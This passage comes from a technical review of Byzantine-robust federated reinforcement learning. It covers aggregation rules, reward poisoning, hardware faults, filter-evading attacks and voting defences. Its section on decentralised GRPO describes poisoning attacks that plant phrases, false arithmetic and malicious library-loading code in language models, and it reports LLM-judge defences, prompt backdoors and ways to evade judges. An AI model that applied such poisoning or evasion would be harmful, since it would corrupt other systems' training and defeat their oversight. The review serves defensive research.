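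The server could also treat a zero gradient as an abstention. Maity and Mitra's server does something similar when it leaves out clients that can't reach a state. But with only four gradients left, two colluders would equal the honest clients in number.

### Why gradients alone cannot settle the matter

Suppose seven clients send e₁ = (1, 0) and three send e₂ = (0, 1), which are the gradients from the two rooms. There are two possible explanations:

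- All ten clients are honest, and three of them work in room 2. The correct update is the average of all ten, (0.7, 0.3).
- All the honest clients work in room 1, and the other three are malicious. The correct update is (1, 0).

The server receives the same ten vectors in both cases, so any rule must produce the same output F. The two correct updates are √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 apart. By the triangle inequality, the distances from F to the two correct updates add up to at least 0.42, so F is wrong by at least 0.21 in one of the cases. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the output then has the same distribution in both cases, and the average error is still at least 0.21 in one of them. The output with the smallest worst-case error is (0.85, 0.15), which is wrong by 0.21 in both cases.

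More trajectories can't help because the example contains no noise. More rounds can't help either if the attackers simulate room 2 and follow the protocol there. Auditing a client's history also flags some honest clients. In general, if a fraction α of the clients send a vector at distance D from everyone else's, any rule can be wrong by αD/2. With opposite gradients of length 1, D is 2, so the error can be 0.3 when α = 0.3.

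Gradient errors of the same size can reduce return by different amounts. If the server wrongly trusts the three clients, the mistake mainly changes the policy's behaviour in a room that no honest client enters, although a robot sent there later would follow what the attackers taught. If the server wrongly rejects them, the policy never learns how to act in room 2.

Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, swap honest and faulty roles in the same way to prove where a robust rule's output must lie. They also show that, with an honest majority, a rule can always keep its output within √2 radii of the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. But in the two-room example, (1, 0) lies inside this ball under both explanations, so a server can satisfy the guarantee and still ignore three honest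 clients.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fixing by Mixing* that no aggregation rule can guarantee a squared error below f/(K − 2f) times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their mean, where f of the K clients are Byzantine. With three Byzantine clients out of ten, this factor is 0.75.

The two-room example shows where the figure comes from. Any seven of the ten clients might be honest. If the honest clients are the seven that sent e₁, they all agree, so the server must output (1, 0). If they are the three that sent e₂ and four that sent e₁, their mean is (4/7, 3/7). The squared error of (1, 0) is then 18/49 and the clients' average squared distance from their mean is 24/49, a ratio of 0.75.

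Let ζ² bound the average squared distance of honest clients' true gradients from their mean. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that, for any training method, there are clients for which the squared gradient at the final model is at least of order αζ², however many gradients the clients compute. In FedPG-BR's theorem, by contrast, the Byzantine term shrinks as clients collect more trajectories. This is possible only because all clients share one environment, which makes ζ zero.

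Karimireddy and colleagues prove their bound for general loss functions, not for expected returns. But the single-round argument also applies to reinforcement learning, because the two rooms produce the gradients it requires.

They also describe a condition under which training can avoid their bound. If one model is optimal for every honest client, all their gradients are zero at that model. Honest gradients therefore become more alike as training approaches it, which makes attackers easier to distinguish. Training can then converge despite the attackers, provided the clients don't differ too much. In supervised learning, one large network can often be optimal for every client. In reinforcement learning, one policy would have to be optimal in every environment. A large network can achieve this if its observations reveal which environment it is in, but not if two environments look the same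 and need opposite actions.

### Policy gradients in different environments

Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* that when honest clients' environments differ, the best policy they can share may have to be random. By contrast, a single learner in a fully observed environment always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

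A simplified version of one of their test environments shows why. In building A, going left leads to a place that pays 1 per step forever, and going right leaves the robot where it is. In building B the directions are reversed. With γ = 0.95 and half the robots in each building, the average returns are:

| Shared policy | Building A | Building B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 19.0 | 0 | 9.5 |
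| Left or right with equal probability | 18.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Left first, then right if nothing happened | 19.0 | 18.1 | 18.5 |

The last policy does best because it uses a record of what it has tried. Labbi and colleagues prove that such history-dependent policies can beat every policy that depends only on the current state. History helps because the clients' transitions differ. If only the rewards differ, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning with the average reward, and a fixed action in each state is enough.

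At the equal-probability policy, which is the best policy of this kind, honest clients in the two buildings have equal and opposite gradients. Suppose six of ten robots work in building A and a filter keeps only their gradients. The policy learns to go left every time, and the average return over all ten robots is 11.4. That is more than a third below the 18.1 that the best random policy would give, even though no attacker is present.

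Labbi and colleagues prove that federated policy gradient approaches the best average return up to a gap that depends on how much the environments differ. Their analysis also limits how far one client's true gradient can lie from the average. Ignoring constants, the limit is

$$\zeta\lesssim\frac{\varepsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}+\frac{\varepsilon_r}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε_P is the largest difference between clients' transition probabilities, summed over next states, and ε_r is the largest difference between their rewards. A server might hope to use this to widen its acceptance radius. But with γ = 0.95 the limit is 8,000ε_P + 400ε_r, while no gradient is longer than about 400. Once ε_P exceeds 0.05, the limit is too loose to exclude anything.

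*Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) also found, in theory and in experiments with 16,000 random seeds per setting, that the shared policy falls further short of the optimum the more the clients' transitions differ. Tyurin and colleagues let transitions, rewards and starting states all differ, and prove convergence to a point where the gradient of the average return is small. Neither they nor Labbi and colleagues include attackers in their analysis.

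### Mixing updates before combining them

Karimireddy and colleagues randomly group the updates into buckets and average each bucket before applying a robust rule. ByzPG does this to reduce noise, but when clients have different environments, it also mixes their updates, which makes the bucket averages more alike.

In a supervised learning experiment on MNIST with 20 clients, all honest, and some digits much rarer than others, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. The coordinate-wise median reached only 80.4% because it ignored the rare digits. Grouping the clients into buckets of two and taking the median of the bucket averages raised accuracy to 95.6%.

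Karimireddy and colleagues also devised an attack called mimic, in which malicious clients copy one honest client. A filter can't reject the copies without rejecting the original. With 5 of 25 clients copying, the median reached 64.3% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for plain averaging. Grouping clients into buckets of two raised the median's accuracy to 78.6%.

Bucketing would also help in the sparse-reward example. If the server pairs the ten clients at random, at least three of the five pairs include a successful client with probability 20/21, and the median is then 0.5g instead of zero. However, the median of five pairs can withstand only two attackers, while the median of ten clients can withstand four. With three attackers, there is a two-thirds chance that they land in different pairs and so control a majority of the pairs.

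Allouah and colleagues use nearest neighbour mixing instead of random buckets. The server replaces each update with the average of its K − f nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. They tested the method on MNIST with very uneven data, 4 of 17 clients malicious and five attacks. Across the robust rules, accuracy under each rule's worst attack was 70–79% with mixing, 36–43% with bucketing and 10–58% with neither.

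Mixing depends on a good choice of f. In the sparse-reward example with f = 3, each zero gradient is averaged with five other zeros and one g, so the median becomes g/7. With f = 4, the six nearest updates to each zero gradient are all zeros, so the median is zero again.

### Separate policies for separate clients

A server can train a separate policy for the clients in room 2. It then doesn't have to decide whether they are honest, because they can't affect the policy for the seven clients in room 1. *Federated Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) uses separate policies for traffic lights, grouping intersections by the similarity of their model parameters.

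Grouping clients weakens security because each group needs its own honest majority. Three attackers are a minority among ten clients but a majority if they are all in the same group of five. Grouping Tun and colleagues' robots by layout would have made the one healthy robot in the pillar grid share a policy with the broken one.

A client can instead choose its own partners. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023) proposes a supervised method in which each client sends its model to all the others, receives their gradients for that model, and averages those closest to its own gradient, which it can trust as a reference. In reinforcement learning, this method would require many more trajectories, because the other clients would have to run each client's policy to compute those gradients. With ten clients, each would need to collect about ten times as many.

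Mak and colleagues treat clients as partners if their Q-learning tables move closer together over time. The server then updates each client's table using only partners that report better performance. This speeds up learning among honest clients but would be easy to abuse. An attacker could gradually move its table towards a victim's and report excellent performance. If the victim were the best honest client, no honest partner would report better performance, so the attacker's table could become the only one used to update the victim's.

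Other methods share only part of what clients learn. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026) combines a shared representation with a personal policy for each client. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) trains a common starting point that each client adapts with a local gradient step. *FedGuide* (2026) keeps policies local and links clients through learned models of behaviour. An attacker can still influence whatever the clients share, so that part needs its own defence.

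*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) adds such a defence for small power networks with different equipment. Each power network keeps its own layers for choosing actions, and the server applies a trimmed mean to the shared layers. The convergence result cited in the paper requires fewer than a quarter of the clients to be Byzantine, so none of the four power networks in the simulations can be. The server also weights clients by self-reported rewards and alarm scores, which a malicious client could inflate.

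### Trusted references and atypical clients

The impossibility proof doesn't apply when the server has a trusted reference, because the reference gives it information that doesn't come from the clients. But the reference has to cover every kind of honest environment. If an FLTrust server has a copy of only room 1, the server's gradient is perpendicular to e₂, so the three clients in room 2 get no weight.

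Even with a perfect reference, the minority gets too little weight. If the server's gradient is (0.7, 0.3), FLTrust gives the clients in room 2 only 16% of the total weight instead of 30%. Relying on a reference also makes the server a more valuable target, because anyone who alters its simulator can change which clients it trusts.

*Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) studies supervised learning on images and compares how models process a fixed set of inputs instead of comparing gradients. The server records which units of the network are active for each of 128 test images and uses this to compute how similarly the network treats each pair of images. A client's divergence measures how much its local training changed these similarities. The server subtracts the median from each client's divergence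 and divides by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few outliers barely affect.

In tests by Pérez-Corral and colleagues, one of ten clients had noisy, rotated or blurred images, and that client consistently had the highest score. The other clients' data differed only moderately. In a separate experiment with strongly uneven data and no corrupted client, some honest clients also stayed far from the rest. The researchers didn't test detection in that setting, report a false-positive rate or include an adversary.

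The score would fail in the sparse-reward example. Six clients return the policy unchanged, so their divergence is zero, and so are the median and the median absolute deviation. The score is then divided by only the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the four clients that learned something get enormous scores.

No reinforcement-learning study appears to report how often a similarity filter rejects honest clients in very different environments. Fang and colleagues tested only mild noise in the rewards. Peivand and Nosratabadi's false-positive rate counts false alarms about sensor readings, not honest clients that the server excluded.

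## Corrupted rewards, faulty hardware and poisoned examples

A client can compute its gradient correctly and still send a harmful one if the experience it used is wrong. Suppose that in the two-lever task a faulty sensor makes the left lever appear to give a reward 40% of the time and the right lever 60%, when the true rates are the reverse. The client's average gradient is then −0.05 instead of 0.05.

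After a single pull, the faulty client and an honest one have the same possible gradient values, so no single gradient can identify the faulty client. After 100 pulls, about 93% of the faulty client's gradients favour the worse lever, compared with 7% of an honest client's. But an honest client whose right lever actually gives higher rewards would send the same gradients as the faulty one.

Robust aggregation still helps if such clients are a minority, but not if the fault is in something all clients share, such as the server or a pool of training examples. FedPG-BR, for example, withstood a minority of clients that took random actions.

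### Poisoned rewards

*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) considers attackers who change the states, actions or rewards that a client observes. Its experiments change only rewards, which are the focus of a later version, *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024). The corrupted client may be malicious or a victim, such as a device whose sensors receive false signals. The attacker knows the shared policy and its own client's experience, but not the equations that govern the environment.

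The experiments covered CartPole, InvertedPendulum, LunarLander and the simulated locomotion tasks Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Clients trained locally with either a basic policy gradient or PPO, and the server averaged their parameters over 200 rounds. In most tests, the attacker corrupted one client and could change its rewards by only a small total amount.

One corrupted client was enough to lower the return of a small group. With the basic policy gradient, the attack worked in groups of up to four clients on CartPole and Hopper, and up to three on InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. With PPO, the limit was three on InvertedPendulum and four on the other tasks, and the damage appeared in fewer rounds. The corrupted client therefore made up 25% to 33% of the largest groups affected. Ma and colleagues show the drop in return only as training curves, without figures. It was clear on CartPole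 but less so on InvertedPendulum, where returns varied more.

The share of corrupted clients mattered more than the total number of clients. On CartPole, the attack kept working as the group grew from 4 to 100 clients, as long as that share stayed the same. Random changes to the rewards did little harm under PPO because the honest clients outweighed them.

When the attacker could change rewards by 100 times as much, one corrupted client could spoil training for a group of 100. A distance filter could probably stop such an attack more easily, because very large false rewards tend to produce very long gradients. Smaller changes to rewards are harder to detect but require the attacker to control a larger share of the clients. Ma and colleagues showed that plain averaging is vulnerable. They didn't test FedPG-BR, a median or a trimmed mean, so their results don't show whether robust aggregation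 would also fail.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows, for a single learner, that a malicious simulator can corrupt experience and plant a backdoor without changing or even observing the rewards, and that the backdoor can carry over to a real robot. If all clients used that simulator, the corruption would affect all their gradients.

### Weighting clients by their policies' returns

The defence that Ma and colleagues propose ignores the gradients and tests the policies. The server runs each client's policy for ten episodes and computes its mean return R̄ᵢ. It then averages the policies' parameters with weights

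$$c_i=\frac{\bar R_i}{\sum_j \bar R_j}$$

Ma and colleagues tested this with two clients, one of them corrupted. Comparing the two updates cannot show which is wrong, because each is equally far from the other, but testing the policies can if the corrupted one performs worse. The weighting reduced the damage on CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d, although the return often stayed lower than in training without an attack. The defence failed on HalfCheetah, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the task.

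The formula may have contributed, because an untrained policy usually earns a negative return on HalfCheetah. If the two policies earn −100 and −300, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the worse policy gets three times the weight of the better one. A server could avoid this by ranking the policies or by shifting the returns so that all are positive.

Weights proportional to return also differ too little to stop subtle damage. If three of ten clients send policies that earn 90% as much as the others, their combined weight falls only from 30% to 28%. They could keep pushing the shared policy in a harmful direction for many rounds.

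The server also needs an environment to run the tests in. Ma and colleagues criticise earlier fault-tolerant methods for giving the server access to the clients' environments, which they regard as a privacy leak, but their own defence needs similar access or a good simulator. The tests may also give an honest client from an unusual building a lower score, as may happen with a trusted reference gradient.

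*Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (2021) has clients test each other's policies, so the server doesn't need its own environment. In ComA-FedRL, its method, each client first trains alone for a while. The server then repeatedly sends each client's policy to another client chosen at random, which runs it and reports the return. If a policy's average return is below a threshold, the server communicates with that policy's client less often, doubling the interval each time the client fails again. The server never excludes a client completely, because a low score doesn't prove malice.

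Malicious clients also do some of the testing, which weakens the method. A single attacker doesn't know whose policy it has received, so its best option is to report a low return for every policy. With three attackers among ten clients, a third of the reports about an honest client's policy would be false on average. Colluding attackers could also recognise each other's policies and report high returns for them, though the experiments included only one attacker. The server could limit the effect of false reports by using the median report instead of the average.

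### Memory faults in robots and drones

Hardware faults can corrupt training without any attacker. Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *FRL-FI*, simulated transient faults, which flip bits in memory or during communication and then disappear. They tested 12 clients learning to cross small grid mazes, repeating each test 1,000 times, and four simulated drones learning to avoid obstacles using camera images, repeating each test 100 times.

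Server-side faults did more harm than client-side faults. Suppose that each weight has 16 bits: one for the sign, ten for whole numbers and five for fractions. If the highest whole-number bit of a weight of 0.25 flips, the weight becomes 512.25. If this happens in one of four drones, averaging reduces the error to 128, but if it happens in the server's copy, all four drones receive the full error of 512. With only four whole-number bits, the same flip changes the weight to 8.25. Wan and colleagues tested three formats on trained drones, and the one with ten whole-number bits was the most vulnerable.

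The system recovered by itself from small faults early in training, but large faults near the end destroyed much of what it had learned. The clients then had to train for longer to recover. Groups coped with faults better than single learners, and larger groups of drones did better than smaller ones. When the drones communicated less often, server faults did less harm, but client faults did more because a faulty drone had to wait longer for good parameters from the others.

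To detect faults during training, Wan and colleagues look for a drop in reward of more than 25% that lasts for 50 consecutive episodes in the mazes or 200 in the drone task. If only one client's reward drops, they assume that the client is faulty and replace its parameters with a saved copy, or checkpoint, from the server. If more than half of the clients' rewards drop, they assume a server fault and restore the server's own checkpoint. With 12 clients, this rule gives no diagnosis when between two and six of them have such a drop.

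With this scheme, the success rate in the mazes stayed above 96% despite the faults, and the drones flew more than 712 metres on average before colliding. Both results were close to those without faults.

The choice of checkpoint matters because detection is slow. The server saves a new checkpoint every five communication rounds. If clients communicate after every episode, the server saves about ten checkpoints during the 50 episodes that detection takes, and all of them could contain the fault. The server therefore has to keep older copies or stop saving as soon as rewards begin to fall.

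For trained policies, Wan and colleagues use a simpler check that doesn't involve rewards. Each client records the normal range of the weights in every layer, adds a 10% margin, and skips calculations that involve a weight outside that range. Under faults, the check raised the success rate in the mazes by a factor of 3.3 and the drones' flight distance by a factor of 1.4, and it added less than 2.7% to the running time. Triplicating the hardware, a standard protection, adds weight and uses more power. On a small commercial drone, it cut the safe flight distance by 87.8% compared with the range check.

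### What rewards reveal that gradients don't

Comparing gradients can't reliably detect a server fault. All clients compute their gradients from the same damaged policy the server sends them, so the gradients may agree as closely as before. But the clients' rewards all fall, so monitoring rewards can reveal the fault. It can also detect a broken motor in one robot even when noise hides the difference in that robot's gradient, and it lets operators compare a client with its own past instead of with clients in other buildings.

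But a drop in reward may not show who caused it. Suppose one client sends a reversed gradient and the server includes it in the average. The shared policy gets worse for everyone, so more than half of the clients lose reward and the rule in *FRL-FI* attributes the fault to the server. Restoring a checkpoint repairs the policy, but the same client can damage it again in the next round. A similarity filter identifies the client that sent the gradient and can reject the gradient before the server uses it.

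Reward monitoring also depends on accurate reports. A malicious client can report any return, and a client with a faulty reward sensor may report rising returns while it learns the wrong task. In the two-lever example, the faulty client's recorded reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as its policy learns to choose the right-hand lever every time, while its true reward falls to 0.4. The server would detect the problem only if it tested the policy with a trusted reward signal.

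A server can use both methods, since they fail in different circumstances. But neither helps if the harmful behaviour earns full reward and all the honest participants learn it together.

### Poisoned answers in language-model training

This can happen when several computers train language models by sharing answers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this kind of training with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used reinforcement-learning method for language models. The model is the policy, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and a complete answer is a trajectory. For each question, the participants generate a group of answers. A simple program typically gives an answer a reward of 1 if it has the required format and the right final result, and 0 otherwise. The advantage of answer i is

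$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation. If the advantage is positive, training makes every token in the answer more likely. An answer with the right result therefore also reinforces any false or irrelevant statement it contains.

A correct answer has the most influence when few others in its group are correct. Suppose three of the 12 answers in a group are poisoned but reach the right result. If the other nine are wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of 1.73. If six of those nine honest answers are also right, the advantage falls to 0.58, and training reinforces those six equally. Poisoned answers may therefore do the most damage early in training, when honest answers are often wrong.

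The participants, called nodes, send their answers to each other, and each node computes its own gradient from all the answers. No server combines the updates. Sharing answers needs much less communication than exchanging gradients, but it lets a malicious node influence what the honest nodes learn from.

Blagoev and colleagues ran most of their tests with four nodes, one of them malicious, and models of 1.5 billion parameters. They measured how often the honest nodes' models adopted each unwanted behaviour over 100 training steps, with five repetitions:

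- An irrelevant phrase appeared in almost 100% of answers after about 40 steps.
- False arithmetic appeared in about 90% of the relevant answers.
- Code that loaded an outsider's software library appeared in more than 50% of programs.
- Answers more than doubled in length when the attacker's aim was to make the model wasteful.

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters. The phrase attack failed when every node answered the same questions and the malicious share was very small. When nodes chose their own questions, the arithmetic attack worked almost as well with a smaller malicious share, because the attacker supplied every answer to the questions it chose.

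Comparing the honest nodes' gradients wouldn't reveal any of these attacks. Honest federated clients make independent errors, but these nodes share data, so they make the same errors. If they start with the same model and use the same poisoned answers, they compute the same gradient apart from small rounding differences, so the cosine similarity is almost exactly 1 whether the answers are sound or not. An honest majority doesn't help either, because the honest nodes compute the harmful updates.

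Filtering out answers with unusual rewards also fails, because the poisoned answers earn the same reward as good ones. Early in training, a correct answer may also be the outlier in its group, and discarding it would remove what the model most needs to learn. A filter that rejects the few robots that have reached a goal causes the same problem.

### Checking the answers

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences that examine the answers before any node learns from them. In the first, each honest node runs an incoming answer through its own model and checks that every token is among the 50 most likely at that point. This check takes little compute, and it stopped the inserted phrase and the malicious code. It missed the false arithmetic, probably because the wrong number was still likely enough under the model. It also missed the long answers, which the model itself had generated. The check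 works only if all nodes have the same model, because a token unlikely under one model may be normal under another.

The second defence uses a separate language model as a judge and gives zero reward to any answer the judge flags as malicious. This stopped the phrase and the code. The models at first learned the false arithmetic but began to unlearn it after about 50 steps. The judge also missed the long answers, which were correct but wordy. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a task-specific length limit.

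They also measured how often different judges accepted poisoned answers and high-quality honest ones. All but one of the judges reasoned step by step before deciding:

| Judge | False arithmetic accepted | Inserted phrase accepted | Honest answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
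| 32 billion parameters | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge used in the main tests was the best at catching poisoned answers but rejected a quarter of the honest ones. If a quarter of all answers contained the inserted phrase, about 44% of the answers this judge rejected would be honest. A node that excluded others after a few rejections would therefore lose many honest participants. The largest judge accepted nearly all honest answers but often ignored the irrelevant phrase, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer.

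Using the model being trained as its own judge worked poorly. It had no feedback about which answers were malicious, and it could maximise its reward by accepting everything. None of the attacks tried to deceive the defences, so the defences could do worse against a determined attacker, who might, for example, add text to an answer to manipulate the judge.

A stricter check would regenerate each answer exactly. If all nodes use the same model, a publicly known random seed, and calculations that give identical results on every machine, any node can confirm that an answer came from the model. Blagoev and colleagues describe this approach but didn't implement it. The node that produces an answer shouldn't choose the seed, because it could then try many seeds and submit only the answers that suit it.

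Exact regeneration requires every node to have identical weights after each update, which can involve sending a lot of data. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights don't change in a typical training step once rounded to the 16-bit format used to run the model. Sending only the changed values cut an update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes, and the receiving computers could still reconstruct the weights exactly. They developed the technique to save bandwidth, but it would also make exact checks more practical.

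Even these checks can't detect poisoned prompts. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model trained with rule-based rewards by poisoning only the prompts, and that 200 examples are enough regardless of the dataset's size. If nodes shared those prompts, their answers would pass an exact regeneration check because the model really had produced them. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because its rewards come from fixed rules instead of human ratings that an attacker could falsify, but that doesn't protect it from poisoned prompts. The paper also sets aside the decentralised attacks because it assumes a single trusted operator.

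## Updates built to pass the filter, and voting among separate policies

A broken motor or a faulty sensor affects a client's gradients independently of the server's filtering rule, but an attacker who knows the rule can choose updates that the server will accept and still ruin the policy over many rounds.

### How small deviations add up

Honest gradients are noisy, so any threshold has to allow some error. Errors from honest clients point in random directions and largely cancel over time, but an attacker's errors can all point the same way.

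Suppose that in every round the average of the accepted updates has a random error of length 1, and that attackers shift the average by 0.1 in a fixed direction. After T rounds, the random errors add up to a length of about √T and the shifts to 0.1T. A CartPole run with 5,000 trajectories per client, in batches of 16, lasts about 312 rounds. By then the shifts add up to about 31 and the random errors to about 18.

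Near a peak in expected return, the true gradient pulls the policy back towards the peak. If the gradient grows by c for each unit of distance from the peak, a constant shift d in the gradient moves the policy to a distance of d/c, where the two cancel. The loss of return there is d²/(2c), so the same shift does more damage on a broad peak than on a sharp one. But expected return usually has many peaks, and a constant shift can also move a half-trained policy towards a lower peak. Fang and colleagues give this as the reason that small deviations can do serious harm.

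FedPG-BR limits how far attackers can shift the average gradient, but the shift can still be large. With 30 clients, batches of 16 and the CartPole settings from the original tests, its tight radius is 0.091. If 30% of the accepted gradients are malicious and each is as far off as the filter normally allows, they shift the average by 0.041. This can turn the average up to 24° away from a true gradient of length 0.1, and up to 55° away from one of length 0.05. The server then takes about four steps of its own per round, and each step carries the same error.

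### An attack on direction

Earlier attacks on robust rules tried to move the combined update as far as possible from its proper value, but distance is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the server should take the step (1.0, 0.5). The steps (1.5, 0.75) and (1.25, 0) are both 0.56 away from it. The first is too long but points in the right direction, while the second points 27° away and leaves one parameter unchanged. Some servers also cancel most changes in length. For example, Fan and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.

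Fang and colleagues therefore built the Normalized attack, which changes the direction of the combined update as much as possible while keeping each malicious vector acceptable to the server. They tested it with 30 clients, nine of them malicious, on CartPole, LunarLander and InvertedPendulum. The server used plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or FedPG-BR. On CartPole, they also tested the geometric median and FLAME. They ran four older attacks as well: random actions, random noise and two that maximise distance. Unless stated otherwise, the attackers had full knowledge.

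Of the five attacks, only the new one seriously harmed FedPG-BR. On CartPole, where the return is the number of steps the pole stays up, the average return fell from the maximum of 500 to 101.4. On LunarLander, the return under the median fell from 219.3 to −33.3. Some robust rules failed against much cruder behaviour. With the trimmed mean, clients that acted at random cut the return on InvertedPendulum to 152.7 out of a possible 1,000.

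Attackers with only partial knowledge, who couldn't see the honest clients' updates, still cut the CartPole return under FedPG-BR to 242.6. Attacks that began halfway through training also harmed the policy.

Another test imitated clients in different environments by adding normally distributed noise, N(0, 0.1), to the rewards. With this noise, FedPG-BR's CartPole return under attack was below 100. But this is a very mild difference between clients. If each client draws fresh noise at every step, the noise averages to zero, and all clients still have the same true gradient. The test therefore shows little about clients whose environments differ more, such as robots in different buildings.

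Fang and colleagues support the attack only with experiments and offer no theory of how much damage it can do. They measured each final policy over only ten trajectories and don't mention repeating the training runs. The exact returns are therefore uncertain, but a fall from 500 to 101 is too large for ten unlucky trajectories to explain.

Robust rules have also failed in simulated highway driving. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, policies trained with the median or Krum avoided every collision without an attack. Under three published attacks, their collision-free rate fell to between 9% and 14%, about the same as with plain averaging and far below the 89% that a car reached by training alone. The trimmed mean did just as badly under two of the attacks but stayed at 100% under the third, so success against one attack is weak evidence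 of success against another. The paper's own defence, SecApp, again keeps only gradients close to a central one. It did better than existing defences under thirteen attacks, including an adaptive one.

### Why the earlier tests looked better

FedPG-BR had withstood every attack in its original tests, including one by colluders who knew the filtering rule. The CartPole settings in the two studies were nearly the same:

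| | Fan and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10, three malicious | 30, nine malicious |
| Trajectories per client per round | 12–20 | 16 |
| Limit on trajectories | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| σ and δ | 0.06 and 0.6 | 0.06 and 0.6 |
| Tight radius | 1.32σ at 16 trajectories | 1.52σ |
| Aim of attackers who know the rule | A shift of preset length | The largest change of direction |

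The policy networks and learning rate were also the same, so the attack is the main remaining explanation. Two of the original attacks, random actions and random noise, also failed against FedPG-BR in the later study.

The later attackers with partial knowledge cut the return by half, while the colluders in the original tests barely reduced it. Both groups knew the rule and their own gradients, so better information doesn't explain the difference. Only the later attackers looked for the direction that would do the most harm.

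The larger group may have helped the attackers somewhat. Nine colluders who average their gradients estimate the true gradient with about 42% less error than three can. The filter's radius is also 15% wider with 30 clients.

### One policy for each group

Fang and colleagues propose a defence that limits how many policies a malicious client can affect:

1. The server divides the clients into fixed groups using a hash of each client's ID, which is a calculation that turns the ID into an effectively random number.
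2. Each group trains its own policy, and the server combines the updates within the group using a rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. The groups share nothing.
3. After training, a client that has to act gives its current state to all the policies. If the actions are discrete, it takes the one with the most votes. If they are continuous, such as a force or a steering angle, it takes the geometric median of the policies' choices.

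Under the new attack with nine malicious clients, FedPG-BR's return on CartPole was 101.4 with a single policy and 500 with an ensemble of five groups. The ensemble also raised the trimmed mean's return on InvertedPendulum under random actions from 152.7 to 1,000. On CartPole, the ensemble also worked with three or seven groups, with noisy rewards, and with 40% of the clients malicious.

Two other results suggest that the ensemble needs both the robust rule and the vote. When the groups used plain averaging, attacks still succeeded, probably because nearly every group contained a malicious client. Attacks also succeeded on InvertedPendulum when the groups used robust rules but the ensemble averaged the five policies' actions instead of taking their geometric median. At least one group's policy must therefore have chosen bad actions, since the average of five good actions would normally be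 good.

The trimmed mean of the five actions also failed, perhaps because attackers had corrupted more policies than it was set to drop. This is more likely than Fang and colleagues' explanation, which is that the trimmed mean removes extreme values one coordinate at a time and can't discard a whole vector. An action in InvertedPendulum is a single force, so it has only one coordinate.

### What the vote guarantees

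For discrete actions, let x be the action that would win without an attack, with v_x votes, and let y be the runner-up, with v_y votes. The theorem states that x still wins if the number of malicious clients m satisfies

$$m\le\left\lfloor\frac{v_x-v_y-\mathbb{1}[y<x]}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The last term in the numerator is 1 if y would win a tie against x, and 0 otherwise.

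The proof assumes that a single malicious client can completely control its group's policy. The m malicious clients can belong to at most m groups, and at worst they can switch each of those groups' votes from x to y. Each switch reduces x's lead over y by two.

With five groups, a 5–0 vote is safe against two malicious clients, who can only reduce it to 3–2. A 4–1 vote is safe against one, and a 3–2 vote has no guarantee at all. The tests went far beyond this, even if every vote was unanimous:

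| Clients | Malicious clients in the test | Groups | Malicious clients a unanimous vote is sure to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 15 | 7 | 3 |
| 70 | 21 | 7 | 3 |
| 90 | 27 | 9 | 4 |

The ensemble can succeed in cases the proof does not cover, because the theorem does not account for the robust rule inside each group. Suppose the server randomly divides 30 clients, nine of them malicious, into five groups of six. The attackers can make up half of three groups only if exactly three of them land in each, which happens in 0.6% of divisions. In all other cases, at least three of the five groups have at least four honest clients, so the robust rule has a chance of keeping most of the votes sound.

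With 12 malicious clients (40%), this protection is much weaker. In about 34% of random divisions, attackers make up at least half of three or more groups, so the success reported at 40% may have depended partly on a lucky division. Attackers who can choose their own IDs could also arrange a division that favors them, so the server should assign the IDs or keep the hash secret.

An honest majority in every group isn't enough either, because the new attack defeats robust rules when only 30% of clients are malicious. In *When to Intervene?*, an attack with two malicious clients in each of five groups of six cut the return of an ensemble using FedPG-BR by about 219 on LunarLander and 111 on CartPole.

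The theorem alone would cover nine malicious clients only with at least 19 groups and a unanimous vote. With 30 clients, the average group would then have fewer than two members. ByzPG's buckets have to stay small for the same reason.

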